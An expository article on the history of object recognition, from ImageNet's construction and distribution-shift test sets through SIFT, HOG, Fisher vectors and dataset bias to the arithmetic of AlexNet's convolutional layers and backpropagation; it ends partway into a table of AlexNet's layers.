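# Object recognition from hand-engineered features to convolutional networks and web-scale pretraining

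## Object recognition, ImageNet and what counts as a failure

Object recognition is the computer-vision task of naming what is in an image. The dominant method has changed twice since about 2000. Programs first relied on hand-designed descriptions of images, then from 2012 on neural networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and since 2021 increasingly on models trained on hundreds of millions of web images and their captions. Accuracy rose with each change, but networks trained on ImageNet kept making mistakes that few people would make, such as misidentifying a familiar object seen from an odd angle or in a slightly blurred photograph. Researchers still disagree about what reduced those mistakes.

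In image classification, the simplest and most studied form of object recognition, a program assigns each picture one label from a fixed list. Suppose the list has a thousand names, including "teapot", "coffee mug" and "bagel". Given a photo of a teapot on a breakfast table, the program should return "teapot". It cannot return "breakfast", which is not on the list.

Object recognition is hard because the program receives only a grid of numbers, the amounts of red, green and blue at each point. Turning a teapot or switching on a lamp changes nearly all of these numbers but not the correct label. Most systems therefore work in two stages. They first compute features, which are numerical descriptions of the image meant to keep what matters for the label and drop the rest. One such feature is a count of the edges running in each direction within a small patch. A classifier then uses the features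 to choose a label, usually by scoring every possible label and returning the one with the highest score.

A neural network does both jobs in one calculation made up of many layers of simple arithmetic. The numbers that govern the arithmetic, called weights, are learned from data rather than set by a designer. The convolutional networks that took over in 2012 apply the same small groups of weights at every position in the image.

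Setting the weights requires a training set, a collection of images with their correct labels; training adjusts the weights until the outputs mostly match. Accuracy on those same images proves little, since a program could simply store them all. Researchers therefore keep back a test set of other labelled images and count the mistakes there. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, write the reasoning out. Let $\mathcal{D}$ be the whole population of images and labels of interest. The quantity one wants is the chance that the model $f$ is wrong on a fresh example from $\mathcal{D}$, but nobody can compute that, so the error on a test set $S$ stands in for it:

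$$L_S(f) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{(x,y)\in S} \mathbb{I}[f(x) \neq y]$$

Here $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The substitution works only if $S$ is a fair sample of $\mathcal{D}$, and most of the problems in this field arise when it is not.

### How ImageNet was made

Early image collections were small. Caltech 101, one of the first standard ones, had 101 classes and commonly 15 to 30 training images for each. In *ImageNet* (2009), Deng, Dong and colleagues set out to illustrate most English nouns. They took their categories from WordNet, a database that groups synonyms into concepts and arranges the concepts in a hierarchy, so that a husky is a working dog, which is a dog, which is a canine.

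For each concept, the ImageNet team sent the synonyms to several image search engines. Because an engine returned at most about a thousand pictures per query, the team added words from the parent concept (searching for "whippet dog" as well as "whippet") and translated the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. This yielded over 10,000 candidate images per concept on average, but only about 10% of web image results matched the query.

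Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays for small tasks, looked at a grid of candidate images next to a definition and marked those that contained the object. Each image needed more than one vote, and the number varied with the concept. Two yes votes and no dissent gave 97% confidence that a picture showed a cat, but only 83% that it showed a Burmese cat. So for each concept, Deng and colleagues first had at least ten people vote on a sample of images and used those votes to work out how far to trust each pattern of agreement. They then collected votes on every remaining image until it passed a set level of confidence. An independent group that checked 80 categories at each depth of the hierarchy found 99.7% of the images correct. The group checked whether the named object was in each picture, not whether other objects on the list were there too.

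ImageNet's first release had 3.2 million images in 5,247 categories. By August 2014 the full database had grown to about 14.2 million images in 21,841 categories.

An image entered ImageNet only if a search engine returned it for the name of its class and several workers agreed on the label at a glance. Workers were also instructed to leave out drawings and paintings, though a few were included anyway. ImageNet is therefore a large sample of photographs that people on the web had already associated with the right word, and it covers only part of the range of ways objects can look.

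### The challenge and its scores

From 2010 the group ran a yearly contest on part of the database, and people usually use "ImageNet" to mean the 2012 version of that part. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the rules. The organisers chose 1,000 classes, none of which contained another, and in 2012 replaced 90 of them with dog breeds to make the task finer. Teams received 1,281,167 training images, between 732 and 1,300 per class, and 50,000 validation images, 50 per class, for checking their work. The organisers also published 100,000 test images without their labels. Each team ran its program on these and uploaded the guesses to a server that scored them.

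The ImageNet challenge was much larger than the contest it copied, PASCAL VOC, which in 2012 had 20 classes and under 22,000 images. Until 2014 the ImageNet rules also confined teams to the training images provided, so differences in score reflected differences in method. Later comparisons are much harder to interpret, partly because groups train on private web collections of different sizes. Participation grew after a convolutional network won in 2012, from 21 teams in the first three years combined to 36 in 2014 alone. According to the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), the winning error fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 2.25% in 2017, when the organisers retired the classification contest.

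Researchers kept using the benchmark after the contest ended. Because the test labels stayed on the server, most published work reports accuracy on the 50,000 validation images, which researchers call the test set. They have also tuned their models against those images for years.

Those winning errors count five guesses per image. Each photograph carries a single label, even if it shows a strawberry next to an apple, and a program has no way to know which of the two the annotators had in mind. The organisers therefore let a program name up to five classes and counted it right if the official label was among them. If $d_{ij}$ is 0 when the $j$-th guess on image $i$ is correct and 1 when it is not, the error over $N$ images is

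$$\text{error} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \min_{j \le 5} d_{ij}$$

Top-5 accuracy is one minus the top-5 error. Top-1 accuracy counts only the first guess and is much stricter, particularly because the list includes so many similar dog breeds. The best model Recht and colleagues tested, from 2018, reached 96% top-5 and 83% top-1 accuracy on the same images. The contest entries ranked in the same order on both measures, and the organisers kept top-5 for simplicity. Most later work on robustness uses top-1.

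Russakovsky and colleagues measured human performance on ImageNet classification in 2014. One annotator, after practising on 500 images, had a top-5 error rate of 5.1% on a sample of 1,500, compared with 6.8% for GoogLeNet, that year's winning network. A second, who had practised on only 100, had an error rate of 12.0% on a smaller sample. The familiar claim that networks passed human level in 2015 therefore rests on a baseline that comes from one or two people and depends heavily on practice.

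The mistakes are more informative than the totals. The trained annotator made most errors on dog breeds and other fine distinctions, or by forgetting that a class existed. GoogLeNet was good at breeds but failed on small or thin objects, on photographs with a colour filter (13 of its roughly 100 errors), and on paintings, sketches, plush toys and statues (6 errors, compared with none for the annotator). It also had more trouble than the annotator with unusual viewpoints. These cases barely affected the score because the test set contained so few of them.

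The results also suggested that the networks may have relied partly on texture and background. Among the strongest entries, accuracy was 90.5% for objects with no surface texture and 94.6% for those with a little. Accuracy for very large objects, such as mosques and steel arch bridges, was 96.4% when the task required only a label, but 73.4% when it also required a box around the object. Russakovsky and colleagues inferred that distinctive backgrounds helped the networks label these objects.

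### When the test images change

A distribution shift is a systematic difference between the images a model was trained on and the images it is tested or used on. It can occur even when researchers try to avoid it. Recht and colleagues rebuilt the ImageNet test set by collecting pictures from the same period on the photo site Flickr and giving the same kind of paid workers nearly the same instructions. Every model they tried did worse on the new images, typically by 11 to 14 percentage points of top-1 accuracy.

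They split the difference between the error on the old set $S$ and on the new set $S'$ into three parts:

$$L_S - L_{S'} = (L_S - L_\mathcal{D}) + (L_\mathcal{D} - L_{\mathcal{D}'}) + (L_{\mathcal{D}'} - L_{S'})$$

The last bracket is random sampling error, which should be about one point at most with 10,000 images. The first bracket is the effect of years of tuning against the old test set. If that were the main cause of the drop, the newest and most heavily tuned models should have lost the most accuracy, but they lost slightly less than older ones. That leaves the middle bracket, a difference between the two populations of images, despite the effort to match them.

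The likely source is how much agreement the researchers required from annotators. Recht and colleagues also drew a version from the same pool of Flickr candidates using the pictures that workers had selected most often, and on that version the models scored about 2 points higher than on the original. All the images were correctly labelled, yet the level of agreement required moved accuracy by some 14 points. That is more than the whole spread among the convolutional networks they tested that came after the 2012 winner.

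A model's lower score on new images could mean only that those images are harder for everyone. It counts as a failure of the model when people do not suffer the same drop. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) cite an experiment in which people scored about equally on the old and new ImageNet images. They also judge models by effective robustness, meaning accuracy on shifted images beyond what a model's ordinary ImageNet accuracy would predict, so that a generally more accurate model is not mistaken for a more robust one.

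Distribution shifts can be synthetic or natural. A synthetic shift comes from altering existing images, either with corruptions such as noise, blur, artificial fog or heavy compression (ImageNet-C is the standard collection of these) or with tiny pixel changes computed to cause an error. A natural shift comes from unaltered images that differ in source, setting or style. Synthetic shifts are easy to produce and measure, but natural shifts are closer to what a deployed system encounters. Across 204 models, Taori and colleagues found that robustness to synthetic shifts was at most a weak guide to robustness to natural ones.

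Researchers often use four natural test sets built around ImageNet's classes. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) used all four, as well as ObjectNet, a set of photographs that volunteers and paid workers took of everyday objects with varied backgrounds and angles.

- ImageNetV2 is the rebuilt test set just described: 10,000 new Flickr photographs, ten per class.
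- ImageNet-A contains unaltered web photographs from 200 of the classes, all of which a ResNet-50 (a widely used convolutional network) had misclassified.
- ImageNet-R contains renditions of 200 classes, that is, art, patterns and other stylised depictions.
- ImageNet-Sketch contains black-and-white sketches of objects from the ImageNet classes.

ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch test different things. Low scores on ImageNet-A are partly a result of how it was built, since its images were chosen because a ResNet-50 misclassified them. Networks weaker than that ResNet-50 do little better than chance on it, while accuracy climbs steeply for stronger ones. ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch consist largely of the kinds of pictures that ImageNet's annotators were told to reject, so a network trained on ImageNet has seen very few of them.

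### Four accounts of what reduced the failures

According to the oldest account, hand-engineered features were the weak point in object recognition. On this view, many errors disappeared once networks could learn their own features from a million labelled photographs, and better networks of the same kind would eliminate the rest.

Others think ImageNet networks scored well partly because training rewarded shortcuts, which are cues such as surface texture or a typical background that predict the label in ImageNet but fail elsewhere. They think the remedy is to make networks rely on better cues, such as an object's shape.

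CLIP, OpenAI's 2021 model trained on 400 million web images and their captions, loses about 6 points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, while most ImageNet models lose 12. Fang and colleagues argue that the smaller loss comes from the variety of the training images, not from the captions themselves.

A sceptic could accept those numbers but dispute what they measure. Hundreds of millions of web images may well include many sketches, cartoons and oddly framed photographs, and perhaps near-copies of the test pictures. If so, a test set that was a distribution shift for a network trained on ImageNet is not much of a shift for one trained on web images.

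## Hand-engineered recognition before 2012

Before 2012, most recognition programs computed features using hand-written rules, combined them into one long vector (an ordered list of numbers), and learned only the classifier from labelled examples. If the rules discarded the information that distinguished a teapot from a kettle, training the classifier could not recover it.

The two best-known rules of the period, SIFT and HOG, both start from the brightness gradient, which records how fast and in which direction brightness changes at a point. If $I(x,y)$ is the brightness of a pixel, the program takes two differences,

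$$d_x = I(x+1,y)-I(x-1,y), \qquad d_y = I(x,y+1)-I(x,y-1)$$

and computes a magnitude $m=\sqrt{d_x^2+d_y^2}$ and a direction $\theta=\tan^{-1}(d_y/d_x)$. Gradients are large along edges and close to zero on plain surfaces. They also remove one nuisance immediately: brightening the whole photograph by a constant adds the same amount to both pixels in each difference, so the gradient stays the same.

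### SIFT: describing selected points

Lowe (2004), in *Distinctive Image Features from Scale-Invariant Keypoints*, described the Scale Invariant Feature Transform (SIFT), a method for finding the same points on an object in different photographs. The program must first decide which points to use and how large a patch to take around each. It blurs the image by increasing amounts and subtracts each blurred copy from the next. If $I_\sigma$ is the image after a blur of width $\sigma$, and $k$ is the fixed ratio between neighbouring blurs, the result is

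$$D_\sigma(x,y) = I_{k\sigma}(x,y) - I_{\sigma}(x,y)$$

The program compares each pixel of $D_\sigma$ with 26 neighbours, eight in the same difference image and nine in each of the two difference images at adjacent blurs. It keeps the pixel as a candidate keypoint only if its value is higher than all of them or lower than all of them.

A white dot on a black wall produces one such extreme value, at the blur that matches the dot's size. In a photograph taken from half the distance, the dot is twice as wide and the extreme value appears at twice the blur. The program sizes its patch in proportion to that blur, so it cuts out the same piece of wall both times.

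Many candidate points are unreliable, so the program drops those with low contrast and those on an edge, which a little noise can shift along the edge. In Lowe's example, a 233 by 189 pixel image, the contrast test reduced 832 candidates to 729, and the edge test reduced those to 536.

To handle rotation, the program builds a histogram of the gradient directions around each keypoint, with 36 bins of 10 degrees. Strong gradients and gradients near the centre count for more. The highest peak becomes the keypoint's orientation, and the program measures all later directions from it. If someone turns the photograph by 40 degrees, the peak turns by the same amount, and the relative directions stay the same.

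The program then takes a 16 × 16 grid of gradient samples around the keypoint and divides it into 4 × 4 regions. In each region it adds up the gradient magnitudes in eight direction bins. The resulting 4 × 4 × 8 = 128 numbers form the SIFT descriptor.

Summing gradients within a region makes the descriptor tolerant of small distortions, because a gradient can move by up to four samples and still land in the same histogram. Lowe took the idea from Edelman, Intrator and Poggio's model of neurons in the visual cortex. In their tests on computer models of 3D shapes rotated by 20 degrees, comparing gradients at fixed positions gave 35% accuracy, and allowing the positions to shift gave 94%.

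Lowe chose the size of the descriptor by experiment. He simulated a flat surface tilted by 50 degrees, added noise, and searched for each keypoint's true match among 40,000 others. A single histogram for the whole patch performed very poorly. Results improved as the descriptor grew to the 4 × 4 grid with eight directions, but finer descriptors could do worse because they were more sensitive to distortion.

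The program makes two more corrections for lighting. It rescales the 128 numbers to a vector of length one, because raising the contrast multiplies every gradient by the same factor. It then caps each entry at 0.2 and rescales again. The cap limits the effect of glare or a change in the angle of the light, which can make a few gradients much stronger without altering their directions much.

Lowe's program stored descriptors of the keypoints in training photographs and found the closest stored descriptor to each keypoint in a new image. It accepted a match only if that descriptor was less than 0.8 times as far away as the closest one from any other object. This rule removed 90% of the false matches and under 5% of the correct ones. A 500 × 500 image yields about 2,000 keypoints, many of them on the background, so the program also required at least three matches that agreed on the object's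 position, size and orientation. It could find a toy train and a toy frog partly hidden in a pile of other things in under 0.3 seconds on an ordinary computer of the time.

### HOG: covering a whole window

Dalal and Triggs (2005), in *Histograms of Oriented Gradients for Human Detection*, located people in photographs by computing gradient histograms, now known as HOG features, across a whole window rather than at keypoints. The detector slides a 64 × 128 pixel window across the image, then shrinks the image and repeats the search so that the same window can detect people of different sizes.

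Within each window, the program computes the gradient at every pixel and divides the window into 8 × 8-pixel cells. Each cell gets a histogram of gradient directions, with nine equal bins covering 0 to 180 degrees. Opposite directions share a bin, so a dark coat against a pale wall counts the same as a pale coat against a dark wall.

Suppose that at one pixel the right neighbour is 40 units brighter than the left, and the pixel below is 30 units brighter than the one above. The magnitude is 50 and the direction about 37 degrees. That falls between the bins centred on 30 and 50 degrees, so the program splits the 50 units between them, about 33 to the first and 17 to the second. If an edge crosses the cell, and 16 of its 64 pixels have this gradient while the other 48 lie on plain surfaces, the histogram is

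$$(0,\ 525,\ 275,\ 0,\ 0,\ 0,\ 0,\ 0,\ 0)$$

Moving the edge a pixel or two within the cell barely changes this list. Doubling the contrast doubles both numbers, to 1,050 and 550, which the next step corrects. Turning the photograph by 90 degrees moves both numbers to the bins centred on 110 and 130 degrees, which are zero in the original list. HOG has no equivalent of SIFT's orientation step, so a person lying down gives the classifier an almost completely different input from a person standing up. This is a reasonable trade for street scenes, since pedestrians are upright and the direction of an edge is useful information.

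The program then groups the cells into blocks of 2 × 2 and divides the 36 numbers in each block by the length of the vector they form. If the other three cells in the example are blank, the length is $\sqrt{525^2+275^2} \approx 593$, and the two entries become 0.89 and 0.46. Doubling the contrast raises the length to about 1,185 and leaves these entries unchanged.

Blocks overlap, because the program moves each one along by a single cell. A window is 8 cells wide and 16 cells high, so a block fits in 7 positions across and 15 down. The full descriptor therefore has

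$$7 \times 15 \times 4 \times 9 = 3{,}780$$

numbers. Most cells appear in four different blocks, each time scaled against different neighbours. The repetition looks wasteful, but when Dalal and Triggs varied each stage in turn they found this overlapping local normalisation important for good results. Fine gradients, fine direction bins and fairly coarse cells also mattered. The method separated people from background almost perfectly on the standard pedestrian collection of the time, so they assembled a harder one with over 1,800 annotated images of people.

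### From many descriptors to one vector

HOG produces the same number of values for every window. SIFT produces 128 values per patch, but the number of patches varies from photograph to photograph. A whole-image classifier needs a fixed-length vector in which each position always has the same meaning.

The simplest solution borrows from text search. Researchers cluster the SIFT descriptors from the training images into, say, 200 groups of similar patches. The centre of each group is called a visual word. One word might correspond to a corner and another to a patch of fur. For a new image, the program assigns each descriptor to its nearest word and counts how often each word occurs. The resulting vector of 200 counts is called a bag of words. Photographs of two different dogs can produce similar counts even if no patches match exactly, so this method works better for recognizing classes than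 matching individual keypoints does.

A bag of words discards position, so scrambling the patches of a photograph doesn't change the counts. Spatial pyramids restore a little of the layout by counting words separately over the whole image, its four quarters and sixteen smaller tiles. The quarters and tiles can separate sky at the top of a picture from sky reflected in a lake. With 200 words, the 21 regions produce 4,200 counts.

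Counting also discards how well each patch fits its word. Suppose, to keep it to one dimension, that a word sits at the value 4. Two descriptors at 3 and 5 give the same count as two descriptors that both sit at 4. Fisher vectors keep this detail. Instead of bare centres, the method fits a mixture of $K$ bell-shaped clusters, each with a mean $\mu_k$, a spread $\sigma_k$ and a share $w_k$ of all descriptors. For an image with $T$ descriptors $x_t$, the program records how far they lie from each mean, on average, in each dimension:

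$$G_{\mu,k} = \frac{1}{T\sqrt{w_k}}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma_t(k)\,\frac{x_t-\mu_k}{\sigma_k}$$

Here $\gamma_t(k)$ is the probability that descriptor $t$ belongs to cluster $k$. A second set of numbers measures whether the descriptors are more or less spread out than the cluster predicts, and only this set distinguishes 3 and 5 from 4 and 4.

With $K$ clusters and $D$ numbers per descriptor, the Fisher vector has $2KD$ numbers. Typical settings are 256 clusters and descriptors shortened to 64 numbers, which gives 32,768 numbers per image. At four bytes per number, the vectors for 1.2 million ImageNet photographs would fill about 157 gigabytes, so the teams that used Fisher vectors on ImageNet put a good deal of work into compressing them.

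### The classifier

The usual last step was a linear support vector machine, or SVM. It gives a vector $x$ the score $w \cdot x + b$, which means it multiplies every entry by a learned weight, adds up the products and adds a constant. To train one for "teapot", researchers label each training image $y_i = +1$ if it shows a teapot and $-1$ if it does not, and choose the weights that minimise

$$\frac{1}{2}\|w\|^2 + C\sum_i \max\bigl(0,\ 1-y_i(w\cdot x_i+b)\bigr)$$

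An image adds nothing to the sum if its score is on the correct side of zero by at least 1. Otherwise it adds the shortfall. Minimizing the first term keeps the weights small, which makes the gap between the two groups as wide as possible, and $C$ sets how much of that gap to give up to fit stray examples. For a thousand classes, a team could train a thousand such machines, each separating one class from all the others, and return the five classes with the highest scores.

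A linear support vector machine (SVM) cannot express a rule like "fur counts in favour of a dog only if there is also grass". Nonlinear SVMs can, but they compare each new image with many stored training images, which becomes very slow with a million training images. Fisher vectors helped by putting more information into the image's feature vector, so that a linear SVM could use it.

### Deformable part models

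A linear SVM on HOG features acts as a rigid template. Its 3,780 weights give higher scores to edges where a typical pedestrian has them, and a raised arm or bent knee moves edges into the wrong cells. Felzenszwalb and colleagues developed deformable part models, which let parts of the template move. In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, Torralba and Efros (2011) described this detector as the best of its day and noted that it built on Dalal and Triggs's detector.

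The model has one coarse HOG template $F_0$ for the whole object and several finer templates $F_i$ for its parts. If $H(p)$ stands for the HOG features at position $p$, the score of an arrangement is

$$s = F_0\cdot H(p_0) + \sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl[F_i\cdot H(p_i) - c_i(\text{shift}_i)\bigr] + b$$

The penalty $c_i$ grows with the square of the distance between a part and its usual position. Suppose a wheel template scores 2.0 in its usual position on a bicycle and 3.0 a little to the left, and the penalty for the shift is 0.6. Moving the wheel raises the total by 0.4, so the program moves it. It does this for every part at every location and reports the locations where the total is high.

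Annotators drew boxes only around whole objects, so the training procedure had to infer the parts. It placed the parts where the current templates matched best, updated the templates with those placements fixed, and repeated. Parts could shift to fit a changed pose, but a view that exposed different surfaces needed its own model, so researchers trained several complete models, for example one for side views of cars and another for front views.

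### What the designs could not absorb

Changes of size, in-plane rotation and moderate changes of lighting are simple transformations of the pixels, and SIFT has a step to cancel each one. A change of viewpoint is different because it hides parts of the object and reveals others. Lowe reported that his program reliably recognised flat, textured surfaces tilted by up to about 50 degrees, but 3D objects only up to about 30 degrees. Changes of lighting also disrupted recognition of 3D objects more, because each surface catches the light differently. He advised storing several views of each object.

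Variation within a class was a harder problem. Lowe's program could find one particular toy train but could not recognise trains in general. Visual words and Fisher vectors made class-level recognition possible, but they lacked the geometric check that had protected Lowe's program from clutter. That check required at least three matches to agree on an object's pose, which is unlikely to happen by chance even if over 99% of the matches in the picture are wrong. A bag of words counts the patches of a teapot together with those of the tablecloth under it, and if teapots in the training photographs usually stand on tablecloths, the SVM gives tablecloth patches a positive weight.

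Lowe ended his paper with suggestions for further research, including learning features suited to particular object categories, which would have removed the fixed first step of extracting hand-designed features.

### The 2010 and 2011 ImageNet challenges

The first two ImageNet challenges tested these methods on a thousand classes. In 2010 the contest drew 35 entries from 11 teams. A joint team from NEC Labs America, the University of Illinois and Rutgers won with a top-5 error of 28.2%, according to ImageNet's published results. The team combined SIFT with local binary patterns, a texture feature that records which of a pixel's neighbours are brighter, and classified the images with SVMs. Xerox Research Centre Europe came second at 33.6% with Fisher vectors.

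Entries that used SIFT had error rates from 28.2% to over 75%, so a great deal depended on what a team did with the features after computing them. The winning team also submitted versions that used the same SIFT and texture features but differed in how they encoded them into a vector. The version with one encoding had 34.6% error, and the version with two had 28.8%. Adding the second encoding reduced the error by more than the gap between first and second place.

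Xerox won in 2011 with an error of 25.8%, using compressed Fisher vectors and one linear SVM per class. This was 2.4 points lower than the winning error in 2010, but the two results are not directly comparable because, according to Russakovsky and colleagues, the organisers replaced 321 of the thousand classes between the two years.

In 2011 the ImageNet challenge added a task that required a box around the object as well as a label. Xerox's error was 25.8% for labels alone and 56.5% when the box also had to be correct. The University of Amsterdam, whose method first proposed regions likely to contain an object, had a higher error for labels alone (31.0%) but a lower one for labels and boxes together (42.5%). A program could label an image correctly using a vector pooled over the whole image, with no record of where the object was, so a low labelling error did not show that it had distinguished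 the object from its surroundings.

Hand-engineered methods then made little visible progress. In 2012, the year a convolutional network won the ImageNet challenge, an Oxford entry that used Fisher vectors over SIFT and colour had an error of 27.3% (ImageNet, 2012), and adding scores from deformable part models and other classifiers lowered it only to 27.1%. The dog breeds added that year may hide some improvement, but adding more components to the same features was bringing very small gains.

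### Training on one dataset, testing on another

All these scores come from test images gathered in the same way as the training images. Torralba and Efros tested what happened when the training and test images came from different datasets. They chose six datasets in active use, including ImageNet, PASCAL VOC and Caltech 101, and two objects that all six contained, cars and people. They used HOG with a linear SVM for detection and a bag of words with a nonlinear SVM for classification, which here meant picking out the images that contained the object.

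They trained every classifier on the same amount of data so that the datasets would be comparable: 500 images with the object and 2,000 without for classification, and 100 with and 1,000 without for detection. They tested each classifier on all six datasets and averaged the results of 20 runs. They measured average precision, which is 100 when a classifier ranks every real car above everything else, and falls as false alarms move up the ranking.

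| Task | Same dataset | The other five datasets | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car classification | 53.4 | 27.5 | 25.9 |
| Car detection | 72.4 | 44.8 | 27.6 |
| Person classification | 43.7 | 23.4 | 20.3 |
| Person detection | 71.1 | 45.6 | 25.5 |

In relative terms, car classification scores fell by almost half and car detection scores by 38%. The paper prints 48% for detection, but this does not match its own averages. Differences in test set difficulty cannot explain these drops, because each test set counts equally in both columns.

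How far a car detector's score fell on other datasets' images depended heavily on the dataset it was trained on. A detector trained on Caltech 101 scored 100 on Caltech's own test images and 22.2 on the others. One trained on ImageNet fell from 60.7 to 49.9. One trained on PASCAL VOC fell only from 62.1 to 59.4, partly because PASCAL's own test images were among the hardest. Torralba and Efros concluded that Caltech 101 should have been retired long before, and that the newer datasets were improving.

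They also trained a linear SVM to guess which of twelve datasets an image came from, and it was right 39% of the time, against 8% for random guessing. Even when the images were cropped to show only cars, the program picked the correct dataset out of five 61% of the time, against 20% by chance. Caltech's cars were mostly seen from the side, ImageNet had many racing cars, and the cars in LabelMe, a collection of street and indoor scenes, were often partly hidden behind small objects.

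Some of the bias lay in the negative examples, the images without the object. Torralba and Efros tested each car detector on cars from its own dataset but drew the negative examples from all six datasets. Detectors trained on PASCAL, LabelMe and SUN09, another collection of scenes, lost between 16% and 20% of their score because unfamiliar backgrounds set off false alarms. The ImageNet detector lost nothing, which they attributed to the variety of its negative examples. In their example, if nearly every boat in a dataset is on water, a classifier needs many images of rivers and lakes without boats to learn the boat and not the water.

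More data from elsewhere was a poor substitute for the right data. Torralba and Efros defined the value $\alpha$ of a training example from dataset $i$, for a test on dataset $j$, by

$$\text{AP}^j_j(n) = \text{AP}^j_i(n/\alpha)$$

where $\text{AP}^j_i(n)$ is the average precision on $j$ after training on $n$ examples from $i$. A car from LabelMe was worth 0.26 of a car from PASCAL on the PASCAL test. Accuracy grew only with the logarithm of the number of examples, so they estimated that a gain of perhaps 10 points over a detector trained on PASCAL's 1,250 cars would take about 50,000 cars from LabelMe.

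Some of the failures blamed on hand-engineered features came from the training data. When Torralba and Efros kept the features fixed and changed only the source of the training images, scores fell by a third to a half. They considered the objection that the algorithms were to blame, since people also learn to see in a limited environment and cope well outside it. They answered that if a dataset defines a car as the rear view of a racing car, no reasonable algorithm will recognise a family car from the side.

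That answer works for extreme cases like Caltech 101, but the experiment compared no alternative features across the broader datasets, so it could not show how much a better representation would have helped there. It also covered only two objects and used small training sets. Fisher-vector classifiers trained on the full ImageNet challenge data also lost accuracy when later tested on ImageNetV2, so more training data alone did not solve the problem.

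Khosla, Zhou and colleagues (2012), in *Undoing the Damage of Dataset Bias*, tried to correct for this bias during training. Their model learned one set of weights shared by all the datasets, meant to capture what an object such as a car looks like in general, and a separate set for each dataset's peculiarities. They found that this helped when a classifier learned from several datasets at once.

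## The case that learned features solved the problem

Torralba and Efros kept the features fixed and changed the training images. The 2012 ImageNet challenge came close to the reverse experiment, with two teams using the same 1.2 million labelled photographs. The University of Tokyo team computed SIFT and other hand-engineered features and had a top-5 error of 26.2%. The University of Toronto team trained a convolutional network directly on the pixel values and had an error of 16.4%.

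Many researchers concluded that hand-written rules had limited the older programs by discarding information that a network learning every stage could keep. If they were right, learned features should also help on image collections the network had never trained on, and better networks should keep lowering the error. Both happened between 2012 and 2015.

### What a convolutional layer computes

For each pixel, SIFT and HOG begin by computing the difference in brightness between its neighbors on opposite sides. This amounts to sliding three fixed weights, −1, 0 and 1, along a row of pixels, multiplying and adding at each step. On a row with brightness values 10, 10, 10, 50, 50, 50, the results are 0, 40, 40, 0, and the 40s mark the edge. A convolutional layer performs the same operation, but training sets the weights. Each small block of weights is called a filter, and the grid of results it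 produces is called a map.

The first layer of the Toronto network, now known as AlexNet after its lead author, Alex Krizhevsky, has filters that cover 11 × 11 pixels in three colours. Each filter therefore has 363 weights, plus one added constant. At each position the program multiplies the 363 numbers under the filter by the matching weights, adds up the products and the constant, and writes down one number. It then moves the filter four pixels along, a step known as the stride. If the input is $W$ pixels wide, the filter $F$ pixels wide and the stride $S$, and the program adds $P$ blank pixels at each border, the width of the map is

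$$\frac{W-F+2P}{S}+1 = \frac{227-11+0}{4}+1 = 55$$

The same holds for the height, so each filter produces a 55 × 55 map. The layer's 96 filters together produce 55 × 55 × 96 = 290,400 numbers.

The input width of 227 pixels is a reconstruction. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) gives the width as 224, which makes the formula come out at 54.25 instead of a whole number. Stanford's CS231n course notes, *Convolutional Neural Networks (CNNs / ConvNets)*, include a guess that the team added three blank pixels and forgot to mention it.

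Using one filter at every position greatly reduces the number of parameters. If each of the 290,400 outputs had its own 364 parameters, the first layer alone would need about 105.7 million. With sharing, it needs 96 × 364 = 34,944. Sharing assumes that a feature worth computing in one corner of a photograph is worth computing in the others. This is reasonable for most photographs but less so for some, such as centred portraits, where eyes always appear in the same place.

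After applying the filters, the network replaces every negative result with zero, using the function $f(x)=\max(0,x)$. Units that do this are called rectified linear units, or ReLUs. Without a step like this, a stack of layers would reduce to a single weighted sum, so adding layers would gain nothing.

Pooling, which has no weights to learn, then shrinks the maps. AlexNet takes the largest value in each 3 × 3 window and moves the window two places at a time, which turns a 55 × 55 map into a 27 × 27 one. An edge that shifts slightly often stays inside the same window and leaves the maximum unchanged. HOG's cells give it much the same tolerance to small shifts.

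The next layer applies its own filters to the pooled maps. These filters can respond to combinations, such as a vertical edge beside an orange patch. Each further layer combines results from a larger part of the photograph, and filters in the later layers may respond to whole patterns, such as a honeycomb or a wheel. The last few layers are fully connected, meaning each output is a weighted sum of all the numbers in the previous layer. The final layer produces a score for each class.

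### Training by backpropagation

To train the network, the program turns the scores $s_k$ into probabilities and measures how little probability the correct class $y$ received:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}, \qquad L = -\log p_y$$

Suppose a photograph shows a teapot, and the network gives "teapot" a probability of 0.2 and "kettle" 0.5. The loss $L$ is $-\log 0.2 \approx 1.61$, and it would be zero if the network were certain of the right answer. Calculus shows how the loss responds to each score:

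$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_k} = p_k - \mathbb{I}[k=y]$$

For "teapot" this is 0.2 − 1 = −0.8, so raising the teapot score lowers the loss. For "kettle" it is +0.5. If a feature in the layer below has the value 2, the gradient for the weight that connects it to the teapot score is −0.8 × 2 = −1.6. With a learning rate of 0.01, the program raises that weight by 0.016.

The program also works out how the loss would change if the feature were larger. Suppose the feature's weight is 0.3 for "teapot", 0.1 for "kettle" and zero for everything else. The answer is −0.8 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.1 = −0.19, so a slightly larger feature value would reduce the loss. The program passes this number down to the layer that computed the feature and uses it there as it used the −0.8 in the top layer. Repeating this down to the first layer is called backpropagation. For a shared filter, the program adds the gradients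 from every position where it applied the filter.

In this way, the label "teapot" can change a first-layer filter that covers only 11 × 11 pixels, whereas training never changed the rules for computing SIFT features.

Krizhevsky and colleagues averaged the gradient $g$ over 128 images at a time and updated each weight $w$ with

$$v \leftarrow 0.9\,v - 0.0005\,\epsilon\,w - \epsilon\,g, \qquad w \leftarrow w + v$$

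The first term carries over most of the previous step, which smooths out the differences between batches. The second pulls every weight slightly towards zero. The team started the learning rate $\epsilon$ at 0.01 and divided it by ten whenever the validation error stopped falling, three times in all.

### AlexNet

AlexNet has five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. The number of weights in each layer follows from its dimensions.

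| Layer | Filters or units | Output | Weights |
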